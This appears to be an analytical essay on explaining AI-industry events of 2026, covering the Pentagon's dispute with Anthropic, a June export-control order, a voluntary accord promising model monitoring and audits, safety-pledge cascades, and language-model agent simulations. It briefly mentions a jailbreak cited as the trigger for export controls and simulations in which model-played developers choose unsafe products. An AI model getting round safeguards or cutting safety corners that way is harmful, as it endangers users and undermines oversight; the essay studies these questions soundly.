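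A structural explanation attributes an outcome to a rule, or to the positions available, rather than to the efforts or wishes of the people who fill those positions. Several constraints that the American government imposed on AI companies in 2026 need this kind of explanation.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic comes closest to a case in which the outcome does not follow from individual incentives. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the department would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March, the department confirmed that it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). By Amodei's account, the designation affected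 customers only when they used Claude directly in work for the department.

Courts have split over the designation, which rests on two legal rules. In August a judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the use of the other rule by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems.

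Anthropic lost this work because of its principles, while more compliant companies could keep theirs. Whichever companies agreed, no supplier could have kept limits like Anthropic's, because the Pentagon required them all to accept any lawful use. But the Pentagon depends on its suppliers more than a teacher depends on students' approval of the grading. If all the leading developers had refused, it might have had to drop the condition, so the condition held partly because of the companies' own choices.

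The June order left companies less choice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export-control directive, received on 12 June, that required the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to be sure of complying. It probably had no reliable way to tell who was a foreign national. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

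Anthropic and the government disagree about the reason for the export restrictions. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

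Both accounts try to explain why Anthropic received an order and its competitors did not. They don't explain how hundreds of millions of people could lose a product on the day a single letter arrived. That depended on the government's legal powers and on the difficulty of checking customers' nationality. Anthropic's motives explain little of this, because almost any company would have obeyed.

### A rule that the companies helped to write

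The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is harder to treat as an outside constraint. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

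*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of checks that the signatories promised. Companies should monitor what their models can do and how they behave, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

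It originally had no dates either. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said each company "will aim to have" a board committee review its compliance by the same date (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet every December deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models.

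In Coleman's diagram, the June order is a downward arrow, from a macro condition to a company's situation. The accord needs an upward arrow first, because companies' choices helped produce the rule that later applied to them. Public opinion may have influenced both the companies and the president, with congressional elections five weeks away. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

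The accord's effect also differs between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised access to outside evaluators, so the accord may explain the timing of their audits better than the decision to have them. It could have more effect on a signatory that had no such plans. A shared deadline might also reassure companies that will pay for audits only if their rivals do.

### Restraint that costs something

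Anthropic put contracts worth $200 million at risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms, according to Semafor's *Anthropic holds firm in DoD face-off over military AI* (2026). The company said it "cannot in good conscience" agree to them. The refusal seems to go against Anthropic's financial incentives, though losing the contracts might have cost it less than losing staff or customers who disliked the terms.

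Anthropic wanted military work, with two exceptions. Amodei said in a February statement that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. An explanation of its conduct therefore has to account for why it made those two exceptions.

If "incentive" covers whatever a person turns out to have wanted, every choice follows from incentives, and saying so explains nothing. Anthropic may have decided not to sign because it wanted to protect its reputation, or because its leaders wanted to avoid taking part in something they thought wrong. Had it signed, we could have said that it wanted the money more.

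The economist Amartya Sen made this objection in *Rational Fools* (1977). He used "commitment" to mean choosing an option that a person expects to be worse for their own welfare than another available one. Helping a stranger at a real loss because it seems right is commitment, but helping a friend because the friend's pain upsets the helper is not, since the helper feels better too. A theory that defines welfare by whatever people choose cannot make this distinction.

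A wider notion of incentive can still explain choices if the analyst specifies the motives in advance and applies them to other choices. Suppose a company turns down $200 million for surveillance work, and someone explains the refusal by saying the company values a clear conscience at $200 million or more. The company should then also turn down $50 million for the same work. If it accepts, the explanation is wrong, and inventing another motive to save it would only hide the error.

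A company that cares only about its reputation has less reason to hold back where nobody would find out, while one that follows its conscience should still hold back. The Pentagon refusal was public, so either motive could explain it. Records of projects that a company quietly declined would be better evidence of its motive.

Jacob Coxon gave up unvested equity to leave Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Concern for his own survival doesn't explain this well, because leaving would protect him only if it made the world safer, and one researcher can't expect to have much effect on that. He may have wanted peace of mind or public influence. But Sen's idea of commitment fits at least as well, without assuming that he expected to be better off.

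Why a company held back is a separate question from what effect that had. Anthropic's principles may explain its own exclusion but make little difference to what the military can do, because other leading developers still seek military work. As in the threshold model, a principled company matters more when others are waiting for someone to defect first.

### The dispute over individualism

Methodological individualists hold that social scientists should explain collective outcomes in terms of individuals and their interactions. Holists think some explanations need facts about larger things, such as states, institutions or cultures. In a history of the dispute, the philosopher Jeroen Van Bouwel identifies three especially lively periods: around 1900, the 1950s, and the 1980s and 1990s.

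Individualists start from the fact that only people act. A government can't send an order unless somebody writes it, and the order has no effect unless other people obey. Individualists can describe the other cases in terms of individuals too. The three reviewers' result follows from their votes and a rule that people adopted, and the teacher who allows one top grade is an individual. Knowing people's reasons also helps predict when a pattern linking two macro facts will hold, as in Ylikoski's example of professors' salaries.

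An old objection is that descriptions of individuals already contain social facts. *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered* (Lukes, 1968) distinguishes facts about people that have nothing to do with society, such as the state of their brains, from facts such as voting or cashing a cheque, which make sense only where there are elections or banks. An explanation limited to the first kind could hardly account for any social event. One that includes the second kind is much more plausible, but it relies on institutions as well as individuals. For example, "Anthropic's staff complied with an export-control directive" describes what people did, but nobody could comply with such a directive without a state.

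According to a more recent reply, individuals produce every social outcome, but describing them does not always give the best explanation. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, List's co-author, illustrate this with a closed flask that cracks because the water inside is boiling. Some particular molecule broke the glass, but if it had missed, another would soon have done the same. Identifying the molecule that broke the glass would describe what happened, but we learn from the temperature that the flask would have cracked anyway. Philosophers call a macro fact like temperature multiply realizable because many different arrangements of the parts can produce it.

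A competitor clause can make a company likely to lower its safeguards even when no single rival is likely to trigger it. Suppose a company will lower its safeguards if any of five rivals releases a dangerous model without them, and each rival has an independent 30% chance of doing so within a year. The chance that at least one does is 83%. If one rival released such a model after a hurried meeting between two of its managers, an accurate history of the meeting might suggest that better managers would have saved the company's safeguards. But if that rival had been certain to behave well, the chance would have fallen only to 76%. The clause has the same effect in all 31 possible combinations of careless rivals.

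List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, use this idea to reconcile the two sides. They agree with individualists that political events result from what individuals think and do. But they argue that a higher-level explanation is necessary when a social regularity would hold even if the individual facts beneath it changed. An individual-level explanation is better when the regularity depends on those facts, as in Granovetter's cascades, where a single person's threshold can decide the outcome.

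The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* distinguishes two claims, both called holism. The first is that social science needs explanations at the level of institutions and other social facts. The second is that such explanations can sometimes suffice without an account of the individuals involved. An individualist can accept the first claim and reject the second, because a social-level explanation may be the most informative one available even though its credibility depends on knowing how people would behave.

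Holists can admit that it usually takes evidence about individuals to show that a regularity is robust. In the five-rivals example, the higher-level explanation is better only because the other four might also have been careless, which an investigator can learn only by examining them. The same is true of the June order. The government's legal authority and the report explain most of what happened if any official with the same powers and the same report would have sent the order. But if it took one official who had lost patience with Anthropic, that person belongs in the explanation.

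## Which explanation fits: tests and simulations

Suppose ten companies follow a safety norm, and the number still following it falls to nine after a month, then to seven, four, one and none in the months after that. This exact decline would occur if each company drops the norm a month after a certain number of others have dropped it, and those numbers are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6 and 9. Commercial pressure that rises every month could also produce it, if the companies ignore each other but differ in how much pressure they can bear. The numbers would also be the same if no company changed its policy and newcomers without the norm gradually replaced those that had it.

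The difference matters to a regulator. In the cascade, persuading the first company to keep the norm is enough for all ten to keep it, but under rising pressure the other nine still abandon it.

### The reflection problem

In February 2025, Google DeepMind and Meta each published a safety framework that took other developers' models or safeguards into account. One may have imitated the other, or both may have imitated Anthropic, which had done something similar four months earlier. They may have made similar choices because both belong to large advertising businesses. Or they may have reacted to the same event. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, both companies had promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. That deadline explains the timing, but not why both frameworks made comparisons with competitors.

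The economist Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), he asks whether a researcher who sees only how people behave can tell if a group's average behaviour influences its members. In a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares the researcher to someone watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. The image might cause the person's movements, the person might cause the image's, or something else might move both. Watching for longer doesn't help the observer, who has to know something about mirrors to tell which explanation is right.

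A simple version of his model shows why more data may not help. Suppose each company lowers its safety standard by d points because of outside pressure, and by a further fraction β of the average reduction in its group. If all the companies face the same pressure, the average reduction is d/(1 − β). An average reduction of 12 points could then mean that d is 12 and the companies don't influence each other. It could also mean that d is 6 and β is 0.5, or that d is 3 and β is 0.75.

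Comparing groups can show which explanation fits. Suppose β is 0.5, and the average reduction is 6 points in one country and 12 in another. A company that would lower its standard by 4 points on its own lowers it by 7 in the first country and 10 in the second. A researcher who found two such companies could measure the influence, provided the countries didn't differ in some other way that mattered. But the leading AI developers all watch one another, so they form a single group, with no other to compare it to.

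Manski adds in his 1991 working paper of the same title that a researcher who doesn't already know whom each person watches can't infer it from behaviour. He also distinguishes responding to what others do from responding to what they are like. For example, a company might weaken its pledge because its rivals are advancing quickly, whatever their safety policies. Persuading those rivals to restore their pledges would then not lead the company to restore its own.

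Coincidences are also more common than they seem. If four companies each revise their policy once a year in a random month, there is a 43% chance that at least two of them revise theirs in the same month.

### What each mechanism predicts

Evidence other than the curve itself can help, because the mechanisms differ in what else should happen.

| Mechanism | Order of moves | Speed | Reversibility | Private opinion | Turnover | Effect of a verified agreement |
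|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Companies under most competitive pressure go first | Rises with competition | Only if the payoffs or expectations change | Most want everyone to be careful | Not needed | Enough in an assurance game; needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma |
| Threshold cascade | Least committed first, others after seeing them | Can be slow, then sudden | Lasts if enough return together | Differs between companies but stays the same | Not needed | Strong if enough companies join |
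| Small exceptions | Unrelated to rivals' moves | Many small steps | After an accident or a check against the original standard | People come to think the lower standard is safe | Not needed | Weak, unless it fixes the original standard |
| Mistaken beliefs | Everyone waits, then many move together | Sudden once people learn the truth | Easy | Most want caution and think others don't | Not needed | Strong; a trusted survey might be enough |
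| Selection | After cautious people or companies leave | Follows turnover | Needs new people or companies | Individuals stay the same but the average shifts | High among the cautious | Weak support from those who remain |
| Shared cause | Close together, with no leader | Follows the event | When conditions change back | Many may change their minds at once | Not needed | Weak, unless it removes the cause |

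The last column separates the mechanisms best, but only if the agreement limits what companies compete on. In Gan's model, requiring every company to reserve a 25% share for safety still leaves a 53.6% chance of catastrophe, far higher than under a common rule on research spending. If companies signed an agreement that only reserved a share for safety and kept racing, that would not count against the race explanation.

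A company's speed can also be misleading. Fudenberg and Koh describe a pacing equilibrium in which a firm that is behind always races, while the leader pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. A trailing company working as fast as it can may therefore be part of a slowdown that is going well.

### The pause pledges

Mistaken beliefs about what rivals want are the weakest explanation for the pledges. Anthropic dropped its pledge a month after Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis both said in Davos that they would prefer a slower pace.

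Selection among companies also fails as an explanation, because the same companies that made the pledges later weakened them. Selection among staff is harder to rule out. Jacob Coxon and David Robinson resigned too late for their departures to explain a change in February. But OpenAI lost many of its long-term safety staff in 2024 and added its competitor clause in April 2025. That order fits selection among staff if the replacements were less cautious.

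The small-exceptions explanation fits the way Anthropic loosened its testing rules over several revisions, but not the way it removed the pledge, which it did openly and all at once.

The evidence for a threshold cascade is mixed. Competitor clauses confirm its main assumption, that companies make their caution depend on others'. But Anthropic acted on a forecast, not in response to a rival that had already defected. It could still have been the first company to become less cautious. However, the competitor provisions at Google DeepMind and OpenAI date from 2025, so at least those were not a response to Anthropic's change in 2026.

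A race between the companies is consistent with Anthropic's stated reasons and the leaders' stated wishes, though both are the companies' own words. Anthropic's later training delay counts against the strictest version of this explanation. A shared cause is also consistent with the evidence, since Anthropic blamed ambiguous tests and a government more interested in growth, and its rivals faced both. The two explanations are especially hard to separate because stronger competition affects all the companies at once.

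The other predictions can't be tested yet. No company has restored its original pledge, so reversibility remains untested, and no verified agreement to slow down has ever existed. The order in which the companies moved is also weak evidence, because there are only four of them. With 24 possible orders, a theory that predicts the exact order has about a 4% chance of being right by luck, and one that predicts only who goes first has a 25% chance.

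Manski lists two kinds of evidence besides behaviour, which are controlled experiments and people's own accounts of why they acted. Nobody can assign AI companies to rivals at random, but the companies hold records that come close to the second kind:

- Dated drafts could rule out imitation. If OpenAI wrote its competitor clause before October 2024, it didn't copy Anthropic's.
- Internal votes, with the reasons people gave at the time, would show whether decision-makers were discussing a particular rival, a new law or a test that nobody could interpret.
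- Staff surveys that follow the same people from year to year would separate changed minds from changed staff, and could also detect mistaken beliefs about colleagues.
- Exit records would show whether the people who left had objected more often than those who stayed, and hiring records whether their successors did.

These records would be most useful if several companies released them for the same period, because one company's drafts can show that it was watching a rival but not whether the rival was doing the same.

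### What a simulation can show

Researchers can also simulate an industry. In an agent-based simulation, the modeller decides who the actors are, what each can see, how each one chooses and where they all start. The actors then respond to one another over many rounds, producing a collective pattern that nobody wrote into the program. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, give the example of a flock of starlings. No bird leads the flock, but a program in which each bird responds only to its neighbours will reproduce the flock's movements.

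Reproducing a pattern shows that a mechanism could have caused it. A short program with thresholds and another with rising pressure would both match the decline of the ten companies perfectly, but at most one could be right. Larooij and Törnberg mention critics who object to Schelling's checkerboard on these grounds, because real cities also had structural racism and redlining (denying loans to residents of certain neighbourhoods). A reader who took the checkerboard's match as proof would overlook remedies aimed at lenders.

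The more settings a modeller can adjust, the less a match with the data supports the model's explanation, because a flexible enough model can fit almost any data. Leibo and colleagues point out that slightly reordering the payoffs in a model can change its results dramatically, and that modellers usually have little evidence for the numbers they choose. They favour using language models as the actors, which lets the modeller describe a situation in words instead of assigning a value to every outcome. This removes some arbitrary numbers, but it also replaces explicit assumptions with a trained network that nobody fully understands.

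### Language models as actors

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*) put 24 copies of a language model in a group and paired them at random. In each pairing, both copies picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its last five pairings, and its instructions didn't mention a group. Even so, whole groups settled on a single letter as a convention, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Groups of 200 also settled on one letter.

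The groups also had preferences that their members seemed to lack. Given a choice between Q and M, fresh copies of Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By the third pairing the figure was 56.3%, and M had become the letter groups favoured. The cause was a difference in how copies reacted to failure, which testing a copy with no history could not have revealed. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, a copy chose Q only 45% of the time.

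Flint Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always played the rival letter. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% (one copy in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such copies. In Centola and colleagues' experiment with people, the share was about 25%. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that studying single agents can't fully explain what groups of them do, and that causes are harder to trace when each agent's behaviour affects the others.

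In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), three copies of a language model play a user, a developer and a regulator. A developer earns 4 if the user trusts its product. Making the product safe costs 0.5, and a strict regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. If the user trusts the product, a safe developer therefore earns 3.5 under either kind of regulator, while an unsafe one earns 2.5 under a strict regulator and 4 under a lenient one.

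The researchers also tried letting users base their trust on the regulator's reputation. In single games, this encouraged trust, strict regulation and safe products when GPT-4o played all three parts, but trust stayed low when Mistral Large played them. Buscemi and colleagues concluded that, across all their experiments, conditional trust tended to make developers and regulators behave worse. Because the results differed between models, a government that wanted advice from this simulation would first have to decide which model resembles its citizens.

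*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a larger world with six developers, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In one run, a serious incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in one month. The regulator ordered an audit five months later, and the developer had recovered to about 68% of the market by the end of the run.

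The main question was whether keeping the contents of benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) secret makes scores a better guide to how satisfied users will be. Secrecy made scores a better guide for 10 of 13 benchmarks and a worse one for the other three. On the secret version of a medical test, for example, general reasoning counted for more and medical knowledge for less. Developers had invested heavily in general reasoning, so scores rose although users were no better off.

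When simple rules replaced the language models, 12 of the 13 results went in the same direction, so the finding doesn't depend on the models' peculiarities. Both versions used the same scoring system, however, which the researchers designed and which affects the finding. Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses and make no predictions about real markets. Developers can't enter or leave the simulation, so it provides no evidence about selection among companies.

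### Whether the actors understand the game

*Humans Are More Diverse* checks whether language models understand an AI race before interpreting how they play it. Models could recite the rules and still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate their expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic could change their later choices under the same rules. The seven models had no common strategy, and some with similar overall rates of unsafe play reacted differently to rivals and to falling behind. Here too, different mechanisms produced similar totals, but the researchers could read every move.

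Few studies have been as careful. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations that used language models to imitate human behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour looked believable, and some used another language model as the judge. Most relied on a single run, although the same model can behave differently each time. Even studies that used real data often compared the wrong thing. For example, in a simulation of how a social network's algorithm affects its users, realistic posts matter little if the simulated users don't react to each other as real users do.

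A separate objection is that the models may have been reproducing a result from their training data, which includes the research that the experiment was meant to extend. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the letter-matching game to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success was to repeat it, and many predicted that everyone would converge.

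Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models misunderstood their situation. When asked whether it faced one player or a whole population, every model tested assumed one player. If each copy had repeated its first success, different pairs would have become stuck on different letters and the group would never have agreed. A model reciting the textbook answer also would not abandon an established convention because a few copies kept playing something else.

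The reply is convincing about conventions, because no textbook specifies which letter a group should choose. It is much less convincing about simulations of the AI industry. A model playing an AI company was probably trained on thousands of articles about races to the bottom, and it may cut corners because companies in those articles do. Buscemi and colleagues themselves suggest that GPT-4o's choices may have reflected both the payoffs and what it had learned about the European Union's AI Act and the records of real developers. Executives have read about the prisoner's dilemma too, and Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to play as the theory predicts.

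Modellers could avoid this problem by predicting something that hasn't happened yet, since it can't be in any model's training data. They could publish forecasts of what each company will do if one of them restores its pledge. Modellers who think the companies dropped their pledges in a cascade should expect at least one other company to follow, while those who blame shared pressure should expect none to.
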